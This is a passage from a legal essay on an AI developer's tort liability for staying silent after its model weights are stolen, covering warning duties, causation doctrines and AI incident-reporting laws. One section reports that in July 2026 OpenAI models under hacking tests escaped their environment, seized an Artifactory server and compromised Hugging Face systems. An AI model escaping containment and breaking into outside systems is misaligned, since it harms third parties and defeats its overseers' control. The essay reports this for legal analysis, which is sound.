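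The Directive does give the family a better defendant, the company that made the software whose flaw let the criminals into the hospital. That company undoubtedly placed its software on the market, so the family could sue it for selling a product with inadequate security. The company might answer that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the knowledge available at the time, a defense that the Directive allows but member states can restrict. It would have good reason to complain that the AI developer knew a thief had a model that could find such flaws and didn't warn it. Any claim against the developer over that silence would have to rest on national fault rules, which the Directive leaves in place.

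### The Cyber Resilience Act

A second European law, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847), does require companies to tell people about security problems. Manufacturers of connected hardware and software must report severe security incidents to the authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours of learning of them. They must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. These duties took effect on 11 September 2026 and extend to products already on the market.

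The Act covers products that customers install or connect, and any remote processing those products need to work. It does not cover every online service. A developer's desktop application and the model behind it could be covered, but a model that customers reach only through a website might not be.

The theft would also have to be a severe incident, meaning one that can impair a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or that can put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. The preamble gives the example of an attacker who plants malicious code in the channel that delivers a product's updates. The family could argue that the weights are important data. The developer would answer that the application went on protecting its users' data as before, and this is the more natural reading if the intruder only copied files.

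Even on the family's reading, the developer would owe information to users of its own product. The hospital and the makers of its software would each be entitled to it only if they were customers. Breach can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act does not give an injured outsider a claim for damages.

The makers of the hospital's software have the same duty toward their own customers. Once they learn that criminals are actively exploiting a flaw in their product, they must report it and tell the affected users. That duty would have required them to warn the hospital before it was attacked only if the criminals had attacked someone else first and the makers had found out in time.

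## What would a careful developer have said, and to whom?

Even if a court accepts that the developer owed the patient a duty of reasonable care after the theft, the family must still prove breach, and silence is not always careless. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, a person can be negligent "by acting or by failing to act". Jurors decide, without a formula, how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

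### The Hand test

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand reasoned that omitting a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss.

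Suppose, for illustration, that attacks with the stolen model might cause $2 billion of harm, counting every likely victim and not just the one hospital. Suppose also that a warning would cost $15 million and cut the chance of that loss from 5% to 3%. The expected saving is 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million, which is more than the warning would cost, so silence would be careless. Different assumptions could change that conclusion.

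| Assumption (illustrative) | Chance of the loss without and with a warning | Expected saving | Verdict if the warning costs $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 5% and 3% | $40 million | Silence is careless |
| Software makers can fix few of the flaws in time | 5% and 4.5% | $10 million | Silence is reasonable |
| The model is weaker, so the loss would be $200 million | 5% and 3% | $4 million | Silence is reasonable |
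| The warning prompts the thief to attack before anyone is ready | 5% and 6% | Minus $20 million | Silence is safer |

The last row matters most for a very dangerous model. With $2 billion at stake, a $15 million warning is justified if it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. With $200 billion at stake, a reduction of about one chance in 13,000 is enough. The developer could then hardly argue that warning was too expensive, and would have to argue that it would have made things worse.

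The developer would want to count the lawsuits that a warning might bring as part of the cost of warning. A court should refuse to count suits over the developer's bad security, because otherwise worse security would give a developer a stronger excuse for silence.

The test also applies to each part of a warning. Suppose private calls to software makers would cost $2 million and cut the risk from 5% to 3.5%, saving $30 million in expected harm. A public announcement would cost another $13 million and cut the risk from 3.5% to 3%, saving $10 million. The developer should then have made the calls but not the announcement, even though the two together easily pass the test. The family's strongest claim would therefore be that the developer failed to give the cheapest warning that could have saved the patient.

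### Whom to tell

The makers of widely used software are usually the most useful people to tell. They can fix a flaw for all their users, including hospitals the developer has never heard of, and they can keep it secret until the fix is ready. But they need details, so a careful developer would run its own copy of the model on their products and send them the flaws it found.

Hospitals cannot rewrite their software, but they can install updates faster, check their backups and rehearse working without computers. They already hear this advice constantly, so a bare notice that criminals have a powerful model would add little. The developer would help much more by naming a product and telling hospitals to disconnect it until a fix arrived.

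The developer can easily reach its customers, but they are in no more danger than anyone else unless the intruder also took their data.

A public announcement would reach people the developer had overlooked, such as the maker of an obscure program that many hospitals use. But it would also alert criminals that there is a valuable model to look for, and if it described an unfixed flaw, it would help even attackers who don't have the model. A careful developer would therefore tell software makers privately first and publish the details once they have had time to act.

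A government agency may know who stole the weights, while the developer probably does not. The agency can also contact many companies and foreign governments at once.

### Is it enough to tell the government?

The developer in the invented case told only a federal agency, on day 10. That may well have been reasonable for the first few days, since the agency might have wanted to watch the thief or organize the warnings itself.

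Telling only the authorities becomes harder to defend as the weeks pass, since *Tarasoff* and *Cansler* suggest that one report to them may not be enough. An agency may also be slow to share what it learns. Arthur Coviello, executive chairman of the security company RSA, complained about this to a House committee after RSA suffered a serious theft. His *Written Testimony* (2011) describes a tendency to over-classify information even when an attack happened on a commercial network.

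The Hand test applies here too. Suppose there is an even chance that the agency will alert the software makers in time. Telling only the agency would then save, on average, half of the $30 million that private calls would save. The developer could save the other $15 million by spending $2 million to make the calls itself. On these figures, it could reasonably leave the warnings to the agency only if it were at least 93% sure that the agency would give them in time.

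The developer could have asked the agency whether it had told anyone. If a careful developer had learned on day 20 that the agency had told no one, it would have called the software makers itself or asked the agency why it should not. A request from the agency to stay silent would help the developer's defense, but less than a legal ban would.

### What other companies have done

Jurors often judge a company by what others in its position do. No developer has announced a theft of frontier weights, so lawyers would have to use the most similar disclosures available.

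RSA sold SecurID, a system of small tokens that generate changing codes for logging in to employers' networks. In March 2011 it discovered that intruders had stolen information about the system. Coviello told the committee that RSA announced the theft on 17 March, contacted thousands of customers, and worked with federal agencies and industry groups that share security information. According to ITPro's *RSA* (2012), the company said it made the announcement 21 hours after it first suspected a danger to customers.

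RSA's warning was quick but vague. In its open letter, RSA (2011) admitted losing "certain information". It said it was confident that this did not enable a successful direct attack on customers, but that it might help in a broader one. Krebs on Security (2011) wrote that the announcement had "only fanned the flames of speculation". According to Computerwoche's *RSA detailing SecurID hack to customers sworn to secrecy*, RSA gave fuller details, including a worst-case scenario, only to selected customers who signed confidentiality agreements.

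In early June, RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defense company Lockheed Martin. ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reports that RSA then offered some customers new tokens. Lockheed said it had acted early to replace all its tokens and add other protections, according to Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens*. If the attack had succeeded, Lockheed's lawyers would surely have asked why RSA had not offered new tokens in March.

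The theft from FireEye, another security company, is closer to a theft of weights because the thieves took tools for attacking computers, which FireEye used to test its customers' defenses. On 8 December 2020, FireEye announced the theft on its blog and in a notice to investors, which Board Cybersecurity (2020) reproduces. It had seen no evidence that anyone had used the stolen tools. Its shares fell that evening from a closing price of $15.52 to as low as $14.00, according to Fortune (2020).

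According to Converge Digest (2020), FireEye also released more than 300 countermeasures to limit the damage the tools could do. It was already working with the FBI, according to MeriTalk, but issued the warning itself. Public agencies then spread the warning. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert*, for example, referred readers to FireEye's announcement and listed protective steps.

An AI developer could not copy this response exactly, because a model can find new flaws after the theft and no list of countermeasures would cover them all. FireEye could tell defenders what to look for because none of its tools exploited previously unknown flaws. Still, FireEye warned strangers about the stolen tools before anyone was known to have been hurt, and the family says the developer should have done the same.

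The most recent disclosure came from an AI developer, but it concerned an escape, not a theft. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop.
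- **5–6 July:** Staff found that models had taken control of Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software. OpenAI took it offline and privately told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- **11–13 July:** Models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, connect its models with the attack and tell Hugging Face.
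- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI acted quickly after the alert on 19 July, but slowly if the delay is counted from the break-in. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* emphasizes the longer delay. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, so by 21 July OpenAI could not have kept the incident itself secret.

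OpenAI's warnings became more detailed over time. Its first notice (OpenAI, 2026) contained preliminary findings, and a week later the company added that the models had used a few accounts on other services, whose owners it was notifying. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes growing pressure to disclose more. The technical report followed on 26 August. This sequence is a useful example for a developer whose weights are stolen, because the developer need not understand the whole incident before it starts warning people.

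### Why custom does not settle the question

RSA, FireEye and OpenAI each spoke within days of understanding what had happened. The family would contrast that with the developer's fifty days of silence. But the comparison leaves out any company that successfully hid a similar incident, so it may make disclosure look more customary than it is. RSA and FireEye also sold security, which gave them unusually strong reasons to look trustworthy.

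The developer would not escape liability just by proving that most AI companies would have stayed quiet. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another opinion by Hand, two tugs lost barges in a storm off New Jersey because their crews had no working radios and missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the owner liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution, and some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

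Custom is therefore evidence of what is practical. The three disclosures undermine any claim that a company cannot warn people while it is still investigating. They are weaker evidence that this developer should have done so, because FireEye could offer a ready defense and OpenAI knew its victim's name.

### A reason not to look

Ramakrishnan explains why liability gives companies a reason not to look for dangers in their products. A company that does look can cite the work as proof of care, but the same records may help a victim prove causation. They also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can force them to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers face much less of that pressure, while society depends heavily on them to find out what their models can do.

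After a theft, a company might keep fewer network logs, or tell its investigators to report by telephone and write nothing down. It might also stop an inquiry early and miss something worse. FireEye's chief executive told Congress that its staff discovered malicious code hidden in software from another company, SolarWinds, while investigating a break-in at FireEye (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*).

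Under the doctrine of *constructive knowledge*, the law can treat a company as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court applied this idea to companies selling drugs too harmful for anyone to use. An AI developer that dismissed an alert like OpenAI's of 27 June could not use its failure to investigate as a defense. But the argument works best when there was an alert. If the company had no monitoring, the family would have little evidence of constructive knowledge, though the lack of monitoring could support the security claim.

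Punitive damages can make concealment more expensive. Ramakrishnan notes that they are available for "reckless indifference to the rights of others", and a jury might well apply those words to fifty days of deliberate silence. But because punitive damages depend on what the company knew, they also make ignorance more attractive. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that harms someone and took no reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, which would remove the advantage of not looking.

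Legislatures could also protect companies that report thefts. Coviello told Congress that fear of liability was a significant constraint on sharing information about attacks. New Jersey's law on stolen assault firearms spares owners from liability if they report promptly. A similar rule for weights might bar victims from using a developer's warning as evidence that its security was poor, while letting them prove that in other ways. Full immunity from security claims would encourage more reports, but it would leave people harmed by careless storage without compensation.

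### When the developer cannot pay

Punitive damages are the weakest of these replies if the harm could bankrupt the developer. In the example with the $2 billion loss, suppose the developer is worth only $500 million. Its security was good, so a prompt warning would protect it from liability, but if it stays silent there is an even chance that nobody will find out. Silence then costs the company an expected $12.5 million (half of 5% of $500 million). That is less than the $15 million it would cost to give a warning, even though the warning would save other people $40 million. Tripling the damages doesn't change this, because the company can't lose more than $500 million.

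Liability based on constructive knowledge has the same limit, because the company still could not pay the judgment in full. Legal protection for reporting is less affected because it makes speaking less risky for the company and does not depend on the threat of a larger judgment.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence still works better than strict liability when a disaster could bankrupt the company, because a careful company may avoid liability altogether. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that must choose between a plan with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer plan.

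He also warns that a company that expects a ruinous judgment may take large risks to survive. An AI developer that learned of a catastrophic theft might rush out its next model to earn enough to pay the victims, since another disaster could hardly leave it worse off.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures might make the directors and officers who make these decisions personally liable if their company caused a catastrophe and had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks regularly. Few of them could pay for more than a fraction of the harm, but they would have their own money at stake even when the company had nothing left to lose. He doubts that this or any other change to liability would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks in advance, with independent experts or officials checking the work.

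## Could a victim prove that the silence caused the harm?

Even if a jury decides that a careful developer would have called the software makers by day 20, the patient's family still loses unless it proves that the silence caused the death. Under the usual *but-for* test, as stated in Open Casebook's *Cause-in-Fact*, the claimant must show that careful conduct would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Lawyers commonly read "more likely than not" as any chance above 50%.

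The family has to answer two questions. Did the criminals use the stolen model? And would a warning have kept the patient alive?

The family's best argument is that the developer had to speak because it had created the danger, so the second question is not enough and the family must also show that the criminals used the stolen model. If they used another company's model, or no model at all, the developer was just a bystander who could have helped. This is true even if a warning would have led the software's maker to fix the flaw, which would have stopped the criminals whatever model they had.

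### Was the stolen model used?

The developer has no logs from a stolen copy, so it cannot give the family a record of the attack. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar problem with models that anyone can download, where victims often struggle to show which model the criminals used. The hospital's investigators may recover the malicious code and work out which flaw let it in, but the code may contain nothing that identifies the model that wrote it.

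The best evidence would be on the criminals' machines. If the police seized a server with the weights on it, the developer could compare the files with the original weights, and records on the server might show the attack being planned. An accomplice might also testify.

Without a seizure, the family could ask the court for access to the developer's copy of the model. An expert could run it repeatedly on the version of the software the hospital was using, and do the same with every rival model criminals could have obtained by day 60. If the developer's model found the flaw in 40 of 50 attempts and no rival found it once, a jury could reasonably infer that the criminals had the stolen copy. If three rivals did nearly as well, the test would show very little.

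If equally capable rival models were available, the security claim would be weakened more than the silence claim. Even if the family proved that the criminals used the stolen copy, the developer could answer the security claim by arguing that the criminals would otherwise have used another model. That argument fails against the silence claim, because fixing the flaw would have kept the criminals out whichever model they used.

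### What would a warning have changed?

A general alarm on day 11 might have saved the patient if it had led the hospital to restrict remote access or plan where to send ambulances during a computer failure. But the developer would ask why one more alarm would have changed the hospital's habits.

A warning that named a product to disconnect would make the family's case much easier. If the warning had gone to the product's maker instead, the family would have to prove four things: the developer's copy of the model would have found the flaw, the maker would have finished a fix by day 60, the hospital would have installed it, and the criminals would not have found another way in. Even if each were 88% likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only about 60%.

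Some of this can be checked against records. The maker's records show how long it usually takes to fix an urgent flaw, and the hospital's records show how long it takes to install the fix. If the hospital usually took three months, the family would probably lose on this point, even though the patient had no control over the delay.

The family must also connect the shutdown to the death. In September 2020, a woman died after a cyberattack on the university hospital in Düsseldorf forced her ambulance to go to another city. German prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide but could not establish that the delay caused her death.

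### Two likely facts that are unlikely together

Suppose the jurors think there is a 70% chance that the criminals used the stolen model and a 60% chance that a warning would have prevented the harm. Each figure passes the more-likely-than-not test. But if the two facts are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so the family's full account is more likely to be false than true.

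Scholars call this the *conjunction problem*. Clermont (2018), in *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, uses the same numbers for two elements of a claim and says that the plaintiff wins under American law because jurors test each element separately. Clermont thinks the law is right because jurors report how strongly the evidence makes them believe something, not betting odds, and their belief in all the elements together is as strong as their belief in the weakest one. On that approach, the family's case stands at 60%.

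Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, see no reason to give up ordinary probability. They examined standard civil jury instructions from 47 jurisdictions and found that the instructions in only 11 of them told jurors, in effect, to find for a plaintiff who had proved each element. Most of the others treated proof of each element as necessary without saying that it was enough. Under those instructions, a jury could decide that the family had proved every element of its case and still find against it.

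Few juries would multiply the probabilities of a claim's elements. Schwartz and Sober call such cases "virtually unheard of". Irvine (2024), in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, tested how ordinary people combine the elements of a civil claim and found that fewer than 10% multiplied. Most people averaged, which would give the family 65%. In one experiment, participants gave equivalent answers whether a claim had two elements or four, although each added element should have lowered the plaintiff's chance of success.

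But the family's two questions might both belong to the single element of causation. If so, an instruction about separate elements would not help. The developer's lawyers would want the jury to answer only whether the silence caused the death, while the family's lawyers would ask the judge to put the two questions to the jury separately.

The 42% figure also depends on the two facts being independent, and they probably are not. If the criminals found the flaw with the stolen model, the developer could probably have found it with an identical copy, so a warning would have been more likely to work. If a warning would have had an 80% chance of working in that case, the chance that both facts are true rises to 56%. Schwartz and Sober argue more generally that most facts within one claim are linked in this way.

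### Presuming that people heed warnings

Nobody can prove directly what a person would have done with a warning that never came, so some courts presume that the plaintiff would have followed an adequate one. This is called a *heeding presumption*. The New Jersey Supreme Court adopted it in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993), an asbestos case, according to the court's opinion in *Theer v. Philip Carey*, decided the same day. Unless the defendant offers sufficient evidence to the contrary, the court also presumes that the missing warning caused the injury.

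A defendant can rebut the presumption. LexPlug's summary of *Graves v. Church & Dwight Co., Inc*, a New Jersey appeals case, describes a plaintiff with a history of ignoring safety warnings on other products. That evidence was enough to leave causation to the jury, and the plaintiff kept the ultimate burden of proof. If a hospital had not installed earlier urgent updates, the developer could use that as the same kind of evidence.

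The presumption also varies by state. Kansas, which required a prison to warn its neighbors in *Cansler*, recognizes it, according to JD Supra's *50 State Heeding Presumption Survey*. Alabama does not (Bexis 2014). Neither does California, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case*. Many AI developers have their headquarters in California, so the family would be at a serious disadvantage if it sued there.

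Even a court that accepts the presumption might limit it to people who sell products. If a court extended it to stolen weights, the court would presume only that the software maker and the hospital would have tried to act on a warning. The family would still have to prove that a fix was possible in time.

### Carelessness as evidence of causation

Another doctrine treats the carelessness itself as evidence of causation. A patient named Zuchowicz took twice the maximum dose of Danocrine for a month because of an error the US government admitted. She developed a rare lung disease and died. No one had previously linked the drug to the disease, and too few people had taken such a high dose for a study to be possible.

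In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Judge Calabresi (1998) divided causation into two questions, much like the family's. He asked whether the drug caused the disease, and whether the overdose, rather than the drug at a proper dose, was responsible. On the first, he relied on a lung specialist who had ruled out the known drug-related causes and found that the timing fitted. On the second, he applied what scholars call the *causal-link* rule. If an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a judge or jury may conclude that the act caused it. The defendant may then offer evidence that it did not.

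The family could use both parts of this reasoning. It could try to prove, by ruling out other models and pointing to the timing, that the criminals used the stolen model. Then it could argue that the developer was careless to stay silent because this left flaws open to attack, and that the criminals exploited one of those flaws.

Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, explains why the second half may be weaker than it sounds. In the classic example, an old Louisiana case, a railroad left a station's stairs unlit and a hurrying passenger fell. Darkness greatly increases the risk of falling. But conduct can also be careless because it slightly increases the risk of something terrible, and such carelessness is poor evidence of what caused the harm.

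This situation arises easily under the Hand test. In the basic example, a warning that cut the risk from 5% to 3% was well worth its cost, but it would have prevented only two attacks in five. A victim relying on those figures could therefore show only a 40% chance that a warning would have stopped the attack. To pass the but-for test with such figures, the victim would have to show that a warning would have cut the risk by more than half.

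Abraham adds that the rule works best when there is no serious rival explanation for the harm, but a hospital attack has several. He also doubts that the rule shifts the burden of persuasion to the defendant. It probably just lets the plaintiff's case reach the jury, which can still reject it.

### Damages for a lost chance

A victim who can show only a 40% chance that a warning would have prevented the harm normally recovers nothing, but the *lost-chance* doctrine allows recovery for the loss of that chance. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had allegedly cut a man's chance of living five more years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died within that time even with a timely diagnosis, but the Washington Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Abraham explains that damages in such cases depend on how much the defendant reduced the chance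 of survival.

This approach would fix the problem with the Hand test. Under the all-or-nothing rule, every victim in the basic example loses its case, and the careless developer pays nothing. If each victim could collect 40% of its loss, the developer would expect to pay $40 million (40% of 5% of $2 billion). That equals the expected harm a warning would have prevented, so the developer would have good reason to spend $15 million on one.

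However, many courts reject the doctrine, and those that accept it have mostly used it against doctors. Pressman (2026) reports that commentators agree it should be limited to typical cases, but argues that nobody has convincingly explained why. The family would need a judge who agreed with Pressman. They might do best in Washington State, where *Volk* also let unnamed victims sue.

The doctrine could also hurt the family if a court applied it in every case. With a 70% chance on one question and 60% on the other, the family would probably recover full damages under the usual approach, but only 42% of them under a proportional award.

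### When nobody knows whose model it was

None of this helps much if the family cannot show which model the criminals used. A bold judicial answer to this problem came from litigation over DES, a drug doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters later developed cancer and could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. Justice Mosk (1980), in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, allowed them to sue manufacturers that together had made a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

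In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Justice Richardson objected that plaintiffs could now collect "without any proof that any defendant caused or even probably caused" their injuries. Later California decisions kept the doctrine narrow. One, which Alexi quotes, describes it as a rule for "a uniform product". Mosk wrote the court's opinion in another, *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb*, which found a 10% share of national sales too small.

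AI models are not uniform, and a court could not tell from sales figures which one a criminal used. More basically, every company in *Sindell* had sold the drug that the plaintiffs blamed, but most developers whose models might have helped the criminals have not concealed a theft.

The comparison would be stronger if two developers had each hidden the theft of a similar model. The family could then also cite *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired toward the plaintiff and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he was not responsible.

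### How lenient would a judge be?

Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability rests partly on the difficulty of proving causation. In an example that Ramakrishnan discusses, a developer carelessly skips some safety tests, and its model then gives someone dangerous advice. The victim may be unable to prove that running those tests would have led the developer to fix the model or keep it off the market.

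Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the rules when strict proof would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. He cites the heeding presumption, *Zuchowicz*, and the litigation over DES and asbestos. He also says that plaintiffs with strong evidence of carelessness tend to get some leeway on causation, partly because juries usually decide both in a single verdict. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a crewman went overboard, and nobody noticed he was missing until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain did not turn back, and the shipowner had to pay full damages even though nobody could show that a search would have found the crewman alive.

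Weil's worry applies less to the silence claim, because the main uncertainty is what engineers and hospital staff would have done, and juries routinely judge such questions. Fifty days of deliberate silence would also be the kind of strong evidence Ramakrishnan has in mind. The family could also cite *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which the California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to a hotel with no lifeguard at its pool, partly because a lifeguard could have testified to what happened. Similarly, investigators who had known about the theft might have looked for signs of the stolen model before they disappeared.

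But this leniency mostly helps with the second question. In *Gardner*, nobody doubted which ship the crewman had fallen from. A family with no evidence of which model the criminals used will probably lose, however badly the developer behaved.

### Which losses count?

Negligence law plainly compensates for the patient's death but, at least in California, not for the supplier's lost sales. In 2015 and 2016, gas leaked for four months from a storage facility outside Los Angeles, and nearby businesses lost customers. They claimed no injury or property damage, and the state's highest court ruled that they could not recover their lost income in negligence, according to Justia's summary of *Southern California Gas Leak Co. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2019). Justice Cuéllar wrote in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* that allowing claims based on "mere proximity to an industrial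 accident" would leave courts with no workable place to draw the line.

Other courts have reasoned similarly. Midpage's *S. Cal. Gas Co. v. Superior Court of L. A. Cnty* (2019) lists a New York decision about businesses near a collapsed tower and a federal decision about a chemical spill. California allows some claims for pure economic loss where a transaction has created a special relationship between the parties, but the supplier had no dealings with the developer.

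The hospital's $20 million loss is harder to classify. Suppose that $2 million went to replacing ruined machines, $8 million went to restoring scrambled records, and $10 million was income lost while the hospital was closed. The machines are property. The lost income is recoverable if it resulted from property damage, but probably not otherwise. Recovering most of the $20 million may therefore depend on whether scrambled records count as damaged property.

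Courts have disagreed in insurance disputes about whether losing data counts as physical damage, though the wording of the policy matters too. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal judge in Arizona held that computers had suffered physical damage when a power failure wiped their programming. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court held that losing a database was not a direct physical loss. A hospital suing in California would want to emphasize any equipment that stopped working altogether.

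If the hospital's records do not count as property, it could still argue that it differs from the shops near the gas leak. The criminals chose it as their target, and they attack a limited number of hospitals, whereas a closure has no similar limit on how many businesses it affects. This is a sensible reason to treat the hospital better than its supplier. But if its loss is purely financial, the hospital would also need a basis other than section 39 for the developer's duty to warn it.

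## Do AI incident-reporting laws or a developer's own promises give victims a claim?

Every argument so far depends on a judge extending an older rule to stolen weights. The patient's family would have a stronger claim if a statute had required the developer to disclose the theft, or if the developer had promised to. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, and the developers have published their own safety policies.

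### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face fines for failing to report. The EU's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and only a general duty to report "serious incidents". A voluntary official code of practice adds deadlines.

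The table compares the rules that apply when model weights are stolen. It uses the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the copy of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European penalties come from the AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (AI Act and code) |
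|---|---|---|---|
| When a theft is reportable | Once it results in death or bodily injury | The same | Under the code, without any injury |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement |
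| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | The same | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| Enforcer | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

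None of these laws requires the developer to tell a hospital or a software maker anything.

### Fifty days with nothing to report

Under SB 53, copying weights without authorization is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". In the invented case, the developer therefore owes California no report during the fifty days between the discovery of the theft and the patient's death. The duty begins only when the developer discovers that the theft led to the death, and it may never discover this. New York's law has the same gap.

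The family's lawyers might argue that the 24-hour rule covers a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. They could say that it would be strange to require an urgent report of a risk of death only after somebody has died, and that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally. But where the California legislature wanted to cover danger alone, it did so. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The 24-hour rule is also useful even if it applies only after someone has been hurt, since a thief who has killed one patient may be about to kill others.

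SB 53's second category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that criminals direct probably falls outside the definition, however large it is.

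New York could fix its version without new legislation. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, and the office could try to use that power to require reports of thefts that have not yet injured anyone.

The European code is much stricter. It lists the exfiltration of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a developer that had signed it would have to report the theft by day 15. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying duties from 2 August 2026.

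A developer could still dispute the five-day rule. The code is voluntary, and its glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft that has not yet led to any of these is arguably not a serious incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. The developer's argument has some merit, but it would leave the code's express reference to stolen weights with little effect.

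### Would Congress replace the state laws?

As of early December 2026, Congress had apparently not passed a law overriding the state statutes. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

A draft called the Great American AI Act would suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also change the definition of a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would set uniform national standards for incident reporting and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

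*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a federal duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The federal duty would help the family most if individuals could sue to enforce it. Even if only the government could enforce it, the family might still use the duty as evidence of what a careful company does.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would also override some state laws. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after criticism, the company conceded the wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

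Whether victims keep a claim would depend on how Congress worded an override. An override of only the laws written for AI development would remove SB 53 and RAISE but probably leave ordinary negligence law, because it applies to everyone. A ban on differing state "requirements" could be much broader. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that such a ban blocked most tort claims over medical devices that federal regulators had individually approved, because a duty under tort law is also a requirement. An AI bill with similar wording could therefore end claims over a developer's silence, even if it didn't mention victims.

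A Senate proposal poses a more direct threat because it would limit the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to enforce the law against them. The privacy organization EPIC opposes it in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*.

### Using a broken statute in a negligence case

A victim can sometimes use a safety statute in court even if only the government can enforce it. Under the doctrine of *negligence per se*, an unexcused violation of the statute establishes that the defendant was careless. Under Section 14 of the Third Restatement, the doctrine applies only if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the class of people it was designed to protect.

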